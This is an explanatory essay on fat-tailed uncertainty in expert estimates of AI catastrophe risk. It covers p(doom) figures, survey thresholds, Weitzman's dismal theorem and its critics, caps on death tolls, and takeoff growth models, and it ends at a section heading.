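# Fat-tailed uncertainty in expert estimates of AI catastrophe risk

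## What is being estimated, and what a bound would be

No catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is on record, so researchers estimate the probability of one mainly by asking experts and combining their answers. Many of those answers depend on forecasts of how fast AI will improve, which in turn depend on poorly known numbers, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. Averaging over these unknowns can leave substantial probability on extreme outcomes, which statisticians call a fat tail. Researchers disagree about whether the experts' combined answers can set an upper or lower bound on the risk.

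The figures reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who led the Anthropic team that studies whether AI systems will act as people intend, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal view, not the company's, and Hubinger later called the risk from present models low. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* reports an interview in which Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded that there was a "0% chance" of the world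 ending by 2030.

NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, telling the BBC that 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" and that 1% is very foolish. He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". These statements are compatible. Axios reported that inside an AI company, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A number used that way describes a state of belief and isn't based on any measurement.

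### Why there is no frequency to check against

An insurer can check an estimate that one house in a thousand burns down each year by counting burnt houses. For human extinction, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, call the most directly relevant data "non-existent". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. That does not help much with forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct one.

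A wrong estimate is also hard to expose. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and the decade passes safely. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the outcome favours the second by a ratio of 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Election and rainfall forecasters can show who is more accurate over hundreds of questions, but there is only one question about extinction.

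Some analysts base their estimates on the frequency of past events. Freitas Groff (2023) collected sets of past events that a takeover or extinction caused by superhuman AI might plausibly belong to, and used how often they ended badly as a starting point. The result depends on many choices about what to count, and Freitas Groff does not recommend treating the numbers as final. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, objecting that such probabilities come from no validated model or method.

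Another partial solution is to ask about smaller disasters too. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters give probabilities for losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, but how much they can infer about the larger ones depends on the shape of the distribution connecting them.

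### Distributions and their tails

Takeoff is the period when AI capability rises rapidly, in many models because AI does the research that improves AI. For example, a forecast of the number of years until takeoff is a distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values. The 90% quantile is the value with 90% of the probability below it. The median is the 50% quantile, and the mean is the average of the values weighted by their probabilities.

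A very simple model gives takeoff the same chance of starting in every year. Someone who knew that chance exactly still could not name the year, because chance within the model remains. Not knowing the yearly figure is parameter uncertainty. The yearly figure might also rise as computing power grows, in which case the model has the wrong form and no value of its parameter will repair it. A predictive distribution averages over everything uncertain, the parameters included. For a parameter θ,

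p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ,

which means working out the forecast for each possible value of θ, weighting it by how plausible that value is, and adding up. A best-guess model skips the averaging and plugs in one value.

The tail of a distribution is its far end. A thin tail falls exponentially or faster, as in the normal distribution. With an exponential distribution, if the chance of exceeding some value is 1%, the chance of exceeding twice that value is 0.01%. A fat tail falls only as a power of x:

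P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α).

The power α is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. Suppose 1% of the probability lies beyond some value far out in such a tail. If α is 2, 0.25% lies beyond twice that value, and if α is 1, 0.5% does. When the index is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, but the median and every other quantile are finite. For example, a pure power law that starts at 1 with an index of 1 has a median of 2 and a 99% quantile of 100.

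Probabilities often need a different scale, because the step from 0.1% to 1% looks tiny on an ordinary axis even though it multiplies the risk by ten. On a log-odds scale, which uses the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), 0.1% is −6.9, 1% is −4.6 and 9% is −2.3, so the three are about evenly spaced.

### Events, quantities and severity

Human extinction from AI by September 2036 either will or will not happen, so a forecaster's probability for it is a single number between 0 and 1, which has no tail. This is true even if the forecaster is unsure of the number. Someone who thinks the right model is equally likely to give 1% or 19% should answer with the average, 10%, if asked to bet on the event once. The candidate values do have a spread, but it cannot extend past 100%.

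Only a quantity that can take very large values can have a fat tail, such as the waiting time to takeoff, the speed of growth or the number of deaths. For growth rates and deaths, the tail extends towards the outcomes people fear, but for waiting times it extends towards late dates, so a fat tail there is not in itself a reason to expect disaster soon.

Events and quantities connect through a threshold. If S is the severity of the worst AI-caused event in some period, and "catastrophe" means a severity above s, then

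P(catastrophe) = P(S > s),

the share of the severity distribution that lies beyond s. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had experts build a coarse version. For each of 24 AI risks they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the probability of catastrophe is whatever they put in the top level.

Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, so a power law for deaths has to stop at that number. *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* addresses the same problem for life on Earth as a whole. The fossil record gives the fraction of genera (groups of related species) that died out in each interval of 3 million years, and a log-normal curve fits those fractions well. The tail of a log-normal falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law, so it is neither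 thin nor fat in the senses above. The model then treats x as the magnitude of an event instead of the fraction lost. An event with x = 1 is just strong enough to kill everything, and stronger events have larger values. The chance of total extinction in one interval is the area under the curve beyond 1. Life has survived, so no interval has reached that region, and the estimate there depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

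The shape of the tail can greatly change the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people, and that death tolls above 50 follow a power law. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 16 million times as many. The chance of an event that large is about 2% with a tail index of 0.2, 0.015% with an index of 0.5, and about four in a hundred million with an index of 1. Observing many small accidents would help to estimate the index, but only if the same power law applies to very large events.

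Two people can agree on an event's probability and still expect very different numbers of deaths. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, distinguishes yes-or-no forecasts, which cover only whether a threshold is crossed, from real harms, which also depend on how far it is crossed. Under a power law with tail index α, the average size of the events beyond a threshold is α/(α−1) times the threshold, or twice the threshold when α is 2 and eleven times when α is 1.1. For a threshold as remote as the death of a tenth of humanity, a modest error in α also changes the estimated probability more than a hundredfold. Taleb's view that yes-or-no forecasts are not particularly prone to model error is reasonable for thresholds with many past events on both sides, but it does not apply to one this remote.

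### Thresholds and dates

People who quote a p(doom), the informal name for a personal probability of AI disaster, don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Some mean literal extinction (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Researchers have no "single crisp definition" of "global catastrophic risk" either, according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025).

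One panel's estimates show how much the definition matters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts repeatedly, asked about two thresholds with the same deadline of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put 62% on an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The estimates for the two thresholds differ by a factor of between 12 and 62, which could happen even if all the experts agreed with each other.

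The experts' answers are more likely to reflect different mechanisms for the two events than a single power law. To fit both answers, a power law would need a tail index of about 0.15 for rapid progress and 0.25 for slow progress. This calculation is rough, since the lower threshold also counts costly events that kill nobody, but an index that low would mean an extraordinarily fat tail. For the smaller event, the experts most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If a global catastrophe would come about in some other way, the frequency of these smaller events is a poor guide to its probability.

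| Figure | What has to happen | By when | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 10% | every human dies | within a decade of September 2026 | Hubinger |
| 0% | AI destroys the world | 2030 | Huang |
| 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, to Axios |
| 62% | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | median expert, Forecasting Research Institute |
| 5% | over 10% of people die within five years, given rapid progress | 2050 | median expert, Forecasting Research Institute |

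Such definitions are easily lost when estimates are repeated. Scribner's article includes a chart that puts the chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. The number comes from the MIT FutureTech survey, where the top level of harm starts at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it does not estimate the event in the article's headline. Even thresholds that look alike can differ. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, which is one hundredth of the survey's dollar threshold.

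Press reports also change the period an estimate covers. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) replaced Hubinger's decade with the time before the next football World Cup, which more than doubles the implied yearly risk. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade", although the article itself has "the next decade". Any conversion from one date to another depends on an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% in ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030 and 54% by 2100. If the danger is concentrated in a takeoff around 2034, the same 10% could mean almost no risk by 2030 and little more than 10% by 2100.

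Extinction within a decade would also count as the panel's global catastrophe, the death of over 10% of people by 2050, so the catastrophe must be at least as probable as extinction within a decade. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must therefore put the probability of the catastrophe above 10%, at least double the median expert's answer for rapid progress. Huang's and Hubinger's figures have different deadlines, so they contradict each other only under an added assumption about when the danger arrives.

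### Three meanings of "bounding" the risk

People who speak of bounding the risk sometimes mean only giving a best estimate, a single figure such as 10%, the average of 1% and 19%. That figure is the right one to use for a bet, but it doesn't show how much higher or lower a better model's answer might be.

A ceiling or floor held with stated confidence is a stronger claim. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived a ceiling on the yearly rate of human extinction from natural causes, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a constant rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If μ were above 6.9 in 100,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the yearly probability of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. A looser standard, which rules out any rate that makes survival less than 10% likely, lowers the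 ceiling to 1 in 87,000.

The ceiling's assumptions are explicit, so other people can challenge them. One objection is that only survivors can make the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect and found that it raises the strict ceiling by a factor of about 1.2 at most in their simplest model. The ceiling fails if intelligent observers always need a fixed, very long time to appear, though the team considers this implausible. The ceiling also assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. The researcher Seth Baum, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, cautions that old natural threats may now interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation.

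The method can rule out very little about AI risk, and its inventors do not claim that it applies to dangers our ancestors did not face. With the looser standard, the same formula applied to the four years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 excludes only a yearly extinction probability above about 44%. Even that assumes that AI systems have not become more dangerous since then.

Hinton gave informal bounds when he told an interviewer that the chance of AI taking control is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", as Fortune reported. The range includes the estimates of nearly everyone in the dispute, and it comes with no stated assumptions. It is unclear what "very likely" refers to. In the survival calculation, the confidence is about μ, a rate in a model that could be estimated more precisely with more data. A personal probability has no such rate behind it unless the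 forecaster supplies a model. Without one, a range around the probability can only describe how much the forecaster expects to revise it after learning more.

A worst-case guarantee has no confidence level and holds in every case its assumptions allow. Physicists came close to one when they asked whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. The most favoured theories imply that the risk is zero, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that alternative theories leave the possibility open, so the guarantee depends on which theory is right. Cosmic rays offer some separate reassurance, since they constantly collide at much higher energies without disaster. AI has no comparably established theory and no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. Without further assumptions, the probability of AI catastrophe is guaranteed only to lie between 0 and 1.

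## Theory: how an uncertain parameter fattens the tail of a forecast

A predictive distribution can have a fat tail even when every distribution that goes into it has a thin one. This happens because a few improbable parameter values make extreme outcomes fairly likely, and together those values account for almost all the probability far from the centre. Two short calculations show this, one with an unknown spread and one with an unknown growth rate.

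### A spread estimated from a few observations

Suppose a quantity y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the forecaster knows both. The chance that y lands more than five standard deviations above the mean is about one in 3.5 million. Now suppose the forecaster knows μ but has to estimate s from n past values of y. Those values may lie close together by chance, in which case the estimate of s will be too low.

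A Bayesian forecaster starts from a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about s before the data arrive. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), uses a prior proportional to s^(−k), so a larger k gives less weight to large spreads. Let v be the average squared distance of the observations from μ. After n observations, beliefs about s follow

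p(s | data) ∝ s^(−(n+k)) · exp(−nv / 2s²),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For large s the exponential factor is close to 1, so the plausibility of a very large spread falls only as a power of s. Averaging the normal distribution over these beliefs gives

p(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / nv]^(−(n+k)/2),

which is the Student-t distribution. The chance of landing beyond a given distance from the mean eventually falls as the power n + k − 1 of that distance. This power is the tail index, and statisticians also call it the degrees of freedom. (Weitzman's text puts the degrees of freedom at n + k, one more than his formula implies.)

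With k = 1, a common choice for someone with no prior view of the size of s, four observations give 4 degrees of freedom. The probability of a value more than five scale units above the mean is then about 0.4%, roughly 13,000 times the figure for a normal distribution. A scale unit is √v, the spread estimated from the data. With thirty observations, the probability falls to 0.0012%, which is still about 40 times the normal figure. The middle of the distribution approaches the normal with far fewer observations than the tail does. With 30 degrees of freedom, the probability of a value more than two scale units above the mean is 2.7%, against 2.3% for the normal.

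The extra probability goes to both tails. If y were the pace of AI progress, an unknown spread would make both extremely slow and extremely fast progress more probable.

### A growth rate nobody knows

Let a quantity start at 1 and grow as X = exp(gt), where t is in years. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about the growth rate g follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 a year. X exceeds some value x only if g exceeds (ln x)/t, so

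P(X > x) = exp(−10 · (ln x)/t) = x^(−10/t).

This is a Pareto distribution, a pure power law, with tail index 10/t. The growth rate g has a thin tail, but X has a fat one because compounding turns equal steps in g into equal multiples of X. The tail also gets fatter as the forecast horizon lengthens. Hundredfold growth within 5 years needs a growth rate above 0.92, which is very unlikely under these beliefs, but over 20 years a rate of 0.23 is enough.

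The mean of X is 10/(10 − t) for the first ten years, so it is 2 at year 5, 10 at year 9 and infinite from year 10. The median is only 2 after ten years and 4 after twenty. A model that fixes g at the best guess of 0.1 gives 7.4 after twenty years, with no chance of hundredfold growth by then.

For comparison, let g follow a normal distribution with the same mean and a known standard deviation of 0.1. X is then lognormal, and its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite.

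| Years ahead | Tail index, exponential g | Chance of more than hundredfold growth, exponential g | Same chance, normal g | Mean of X, exponential g | Mean of X, normal g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.01% | practically zero | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1% | 0.016% | infinite | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10% | 9.6% | infinite | 55 |

At 20 years, the normal and exponential distributions for g give almost the same chance of hundredfold growth. The normal gives a higher chance of tenfold growth (44% against 32%) but a far lower chance of millionfold growth (about two in a billion against 0.1%). A fat tail therefore doesn't raise the chance of crossing every threshold, and two forecasters who agree about moderate growth can still disagree greatly about extreme growth.

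The two calculations can also be combined. If g is normal but the forecaster has to estimate its variance, the forecaster's predictive distribution for g is a Student-t. The mean of exp(gt) is then infinite for every t above zero, because the exponential grows faster than the Student-t's power-law tail shrinks.

Feedback can also fatten a forecast's tail. Climate scientists write the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as 1.2/(1 − f) degrees Celsius, where f measures how strongly warming causes more warming. When f is near 1, a small error in f greatly changes the estimated warming. Weitzman starts from a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. By one estimate, gases released by warming soils add 0.067 to f, which raises those two thresholds to 11.5°C and 22.6°C. Many takeoff models contain a comparable loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

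### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman asked how much society should pay to limit climate change. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. People consume 1 unit now and C units later, after accounting for climate damage. Y is defined as ln C. Their well-being, or utility, is C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. The value of one more unit of consumption, or marginal utility, is C^(−η). With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much.

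The present consumption worth giving up for one certain unit in the future is then

E[M] = β · E[exp(−ηY)],

where E denotes an average over the predictive distribution and β discounts the future. If Y is normal with known mean μ and standard deviation s, this equals β · exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. Economists have used formulas of this kind in thousands of papers. If they have to estimate s from data, Y has a Student-t distribution. As consumption collapses and Y heads towards minus infinity, exp(−ηY) grows exponentially while the probability falls only as a power, so the average is infinite.

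*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, lists four assumptions behind the result. People are averse to risk. Consumption growth equals a mean plus a scale multiplied by a standard random variable. The scale is unknown and has a power-law prior. There are only finitely many observations from which to estimate the scale. The random variable need not be normal. It can even be bounded, as a uniform variable is, because the scale has no upper limit and the worst case for growth can therefore still be arbitrarily bad.

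Taken literally, an infinite E[M] means that society should give up nearly everything for a little more safety. Weitzman avoids this by setting a floor under consumption, below which society dies. He derives the floor from a parameter λ modelled on the "value of a statistical life", the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. He puts this at roughly 100 times yearly consumption for one person. λ is much vaguer for a whole society, where it stands for something such as the value of civilisation or of life on Earth. If η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption, or about 1% when λ is 100 and 0.1% when λ is 1,000. The dismal theorem states that, for any amount of data n and any k, E[M] grows without limit as λ does.

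Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 multiplies marginal utility at the floor by about 98. With 4 degrees of freedom, and with both floors well out in the tail, the chance of falling that far shrinks only by a factor of five, so the contribution of the very worst outcomes rises about twentyfold.

The value of civilisation, λ, matters even for a yes-or-no catastrophe, which has no tail. Weitzman calculates that with λ = 1,000 and η = 2, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With λ = 100, the same formula gives 33%. For a catastrophe with probability q, the share is qλ/(1 + qλ), so doubling λ has the same effect as doubling q.

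Nobody has a good way to measure λ. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) asks whether the value of civilisation is just the sum of the values of the lives in it, and whether we can legitimately infer even the value of one life from how people behave around risk. Limiting how bad an outcome can be for each person may not settle the matter either. Millner shows that some rules for combining individual preferences lead a society to treat catastrophe as infinitely bad even though every member's utility has a limit.

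### Why more data do not cure it

Each observation raises the tail index by one, so learning thins the tail. If λ is fixed, enough data will bring E[M] to its true value. But for any amount of data, a large enough λ makes the far tail dominate again. Since λ is unknown, nobody can say how much data would be enough.

Rare events are hard to forecast because they seldom appear in samples. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, an earlier version of the argument, notes that the rarer an event is, the less certain any estimate of its probability must be. A century of ordinary years, for example, is poor evidence about a disaster expected once in ten thousand years.

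A stronger prior could make E[M] finite, for example one that rules out every s above some limit. A prior that falls faster than any power of s may not be enough, because when Y is normal, the average of M for a given s grows as exp(η²s²/2). Even when E[M] is finite, its value depends on exactly how the prior treats very large spreads, and we cannot determine that treatment from the data, for the same reason.

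Learning can still help in practice if it leads people to change course in time. In a climate model that Conte and Kelly describe in their survey, observing temperatures for a few decades flattened the tail considerably, and policy could adjust. They nevertheless conclude that "learning does not make a fat tail thin". Weitzman was less hopeful about waiting to learn, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries after emissions stop.

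### How special the conditions are

William Nordhaus, a climate economist at Yale, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but argued that its conditions seldom hold. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses earthquakes to distinguish two cases. Suppose planners who consider only earthquakes expected once a century ban building within 100 metres of a fault, then take rarer and rarer earthquakes into account. If the best distance changes but eventually settles, the tail matters, and Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best policy exists. This is strong tail dominance, the case the dismal theorem describes.

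Fat tails alone do not produce strong dominance. Suppose 1/C, the inverse of consumption, follows a power law. Expected marginal utility is the average of (1/C)^η, which is infinite only if η is at least as large as the tail index. Weitzman's result is much more general because in his model the logarithm of consumption follows a power law, rather than consumption itself. This is the same difference as between uncertainty about X and uncertainty about g in the growth example.

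Nordhaus also looked for such tails in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, the estimated index was 4.2, which would require a higher risk aversion than economists normally observe. For falls of more than 70%, the estimate was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Economists' usual estimates of risk aversion, η, run from about 1.5 to 4, so the data on the largest collapses do not settle the question. These national collapses may also be a poor guide to a global disaster, since a collapsing country can still trade with others and receive their aid.

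Nordhaus also objected to how the theorem represents knowledge. Scientists' beliefs about warming come mostly from physics, not from repeated draws of a quantity with an unknown scale, and physics may exclude very large values. He argued from ice cores that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. A firm limit like this would remove the infinity.

He also pointed out that a huge expected loss need not change what people should do. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on asteroid defence.

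### Putting a limit on the harm

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grants that uncertainty about a variance can produce a fat tail. He rejects the argument's other premise, that marginal utility can rise without limit, because zero consumption usually means death, which is extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

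Pindyck's example compares an exponential distribution for warming, T, with a power law of index 4/3. Both put about 10% of the probability above 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% under the exponential and 4.1% under the power law. Consumption is 1/(1 + T), so warming of 10°C reduces it by 91%, and with η = 2 marginal utility is (1 + T)². Pindyck then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give the following averages for marginal utility, where a higher average justifies more spending on prevention.

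| Marginal utility stops rising at | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| never | 13.0 | infinite |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending because it puts more probability on moderate warming. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself. But the numbers also support Weitzman. Raising the limit beyond 20°C doesn't change the spending justified by the thin-tailed forecast, while raising it from 10°C to 50°C triples the spending justified by the fat-tailed one.

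This was the core of Weitzman's reply. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls infinity a "side show" and says the main issue is that conclusions change with assumptions nobody can check. He fitted a normal curve and a power law to the same two facts, a median warming of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C was 1.4% under the power law and less than one in a million under the normal curve. He then imagined a policymaker who thinks each curve equally likely to be right. Averaging them gives 0.7%, so even a forecaster who only half believes in the fat tail ends up with one. (The same thing can happen when someone averages several experts' distributions.)

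Other researchers had already found that some limits matter much more than others. In one study that Conte and Kelly review, society would pay 3–5% of its consumption to eliminate climate damage whether the maximum possible warming was 20°C or 50°C. This result depended on mild damage, with 11°C of warming costing only a fifth of output. In another study, which set a minimum level of consumption, society would pay about 10% of its consumption each year to prevent all warming if the minimum was 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it was one ten-millionth. The practical advice may be the same with either minimum. Conte and Kelly note that a standard model put the cost of ending carbon emissions at 7.4% of world output, so a willingness to pay 10% is already enough to justify ending them.

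### Does the argument carry over to AI?

AI came up only in passing in this debate. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Weitzman did not think any of the others was nearly as critical as climate change, but he discussed only genetically modified crops and asteroids in detail. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers have data on orbits and past collisions, and less about crops because there is an evolutionary reason to think modified genes would not spread far in the wild.

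We have neither kind of reassurance about AI catastrophe, so the case for expecting parameter uncertainty to fatten the tail is at least as strong as it is for climate change. Nordhaus's objection also applies, because AI forecasts don't come from sampling a stable process with an unknown scale. Forecasters don't have to use Weitzman's prior, and the theorem doesn't give a tail index for AI.

The infinite averages do not carry over to deaths, because nothing can kill more people than are alive. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) makes this point about wars, whose death tolls have such a fat tail that their mean looks infinite at first sight. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same reasoning to pandemics. Both use a method that Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, present in general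 form. If x is the number of deaths, L the smallest toll considered and H the world's population, it replaces x with

z = L − H · ln((H − x)/(H − L)).

z is almost equal to x for small events but goes to infinity as x approaches the whole population. Researchers can therefore fit an ordinary power law to z and convert back to x to find a finite average number of deaths.

A finite average can still depend heavily on the tail. Suppose an AI event has killed at least 50 people, its death toll follows a power law above that minimum, and any toll the power law would put above 8 billion means everyone dies.

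| Tail index | Chance that the event kills everyone | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 in a billion | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 12,600 | 1.3 million |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 230 million |

With an index of 0.5, half of the expected deaths come from the 1-in-12,600 chance that everyone dies.

The average death toll also depends on how the cap is applied. Instead of counting the excess probability as extinction, a forecaster could cut the power law off at 8 billion and rescale the rest. With an index of 0.5, the average then falls from 1.3 million to about 630,000. Taleb and Cirillo's transformation gives about 1.1 million. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) compares that transformation with alternatives, including a truncated power law. A factor of two is small compared with the effect of the tail index. But the choice of cap determines whether extinction has any probability at all, because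 both the rescaled power law and the transformation assign zero probability to everyone dying. Both methods produce that zero by construction, so it is not evidence that extinction is impossible.

The number of deaths has a known cap, but the value people place on them may not. Someone who also counts the loss of future generations might treat extinction as a hundred times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. With an index of 0.5, the expected loss then rises from the equivalent of 1.3 million deaths to about 64 million. The expected loss now depends on a very small probability multiplied by a very large and disputed value, which is the same problem Weitzman had with λ.

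Estimates of p(doom) avoid part of this difficulty because the chance that a death toll exceeds a tenth of humanity does not depend on the mean. Capping the toll at the world's population leaves that chance unchanged if the probability of larger tolls counts as extinction. Cutting the power law off there and rescaling it lowers the chance, but only from about 0.025% to 0.017% with a tail index of 0.5. The chance still depends on the tail index, and knowing whether the mean is infinite does not help determine whether the chance is 0.01% or 10%.

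The value of survival matters again when people decide how to respond to such a probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a risk of extinction from AI to a model of economic growth in which a planner weighs present against future consumption. In one version, the risk rises over time but stays below a very low ceiling, set by a parameter of one in a million. The planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid the risk, especially if it cares a lot about the future and AI makes the economy grow quickly. Extinction is a yes-or-no event in this model, so the planner would give up that much because of how much it stands to lose, and the result does not require a fat tail.

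## Growth and takeoff models with uncertain parameters

A growth forecast can have a fat tail simply because growth compounds at a constant but unknown rate. Takeoff models add feedback, in which progress in AI speeds up further progress. One parameter determines whether this growth accelerates or fades, and published estimates of it fall on both sides of the critical value.

### The feedback equation

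In September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a working paper on whether automated AI research could compress years of progress into months. The research organisation GovAI summarises it in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which describes the evidence as preliminary. The paper's model comes from the economics of innovation, and Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, set it out as follows. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Then

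dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Doubling labour multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. The parameter β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If software becomes twice as good while labour stays the same, the software's percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β.

Once AI does all the research, labour is proportional to the quality of the software, so E = kA. Substituting this in gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β = β(r − 1) and r = λ/β.

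The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. At r = 1, the growing AI workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and software improves exponentially. Growth slows if r is below 1, while if r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times add up to a finite total.

To find that total, consider A^(−ε). Under the equation it falls at the constant rate εc, so it reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at

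T* = 1/(εc·A₀^ε) = 1/(εg),

where A₀ is the starting quality and g = c·A₀^ε is the starting growth rate. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make r about 1.39 and ε 0.39. They start from software that doubles every 4.5 months, or g = 0.154 a month.

| ε | r, if β = 1.01 | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Time to infinity, T* |
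|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 16 months | 17 months |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 93% | 32 months | 65 months |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 99% | 43 months | 54 years |

Lowering r from 1.39 to 1.01 multiplies T* by 39, and a change of that size is well within the uncertainty of any current estimate of r. Chan and colleagues treat the blow-up as the point where the model breaks down, not as a forecast of infinite progress. Their calculation stops after nine doublings, which take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

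### What chance alone does to the date

Improvements arrive one at a time and at irregular intervals, so Li and colleagues replaced the smooth equation with a random process. Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, and the wait for the next one is exponentially distributed with a rate proportional to A^ε. In this process, the blow-up is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Chance affects only the date of the blow-up, and the size of that effect depends on whether progress consists of many small steps or a few large ones.

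| Size of each improvement | Mean wait (months) | 5% and 95% quantiles | Chance of less than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 and 17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 and 21.0 | 0.7% |
| doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 and 31.9 | 14% |
| tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 and 57.0 | 20% |

All these distributions have exponential tails. A very long wait requires a very slow start, because later improvements come quickly, and the chance of a slow start falls exponentially with its length. When each improvement is a doubling, the chance of waiting more than five years is about 0.014%, and of waiting more than ten, about two in ten billion.

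The relative uncertainty in forecasts of the date does not shrink as the date approaches. When each improvement is a doubling, the central 90% range for the remaining time always runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. If a safety measure takes a year to prepare and must be ready in time with 95% probability, preparation has to begin while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so in that model it is already too late to begin preparing such a measure.

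### What an uncertain r does to the date
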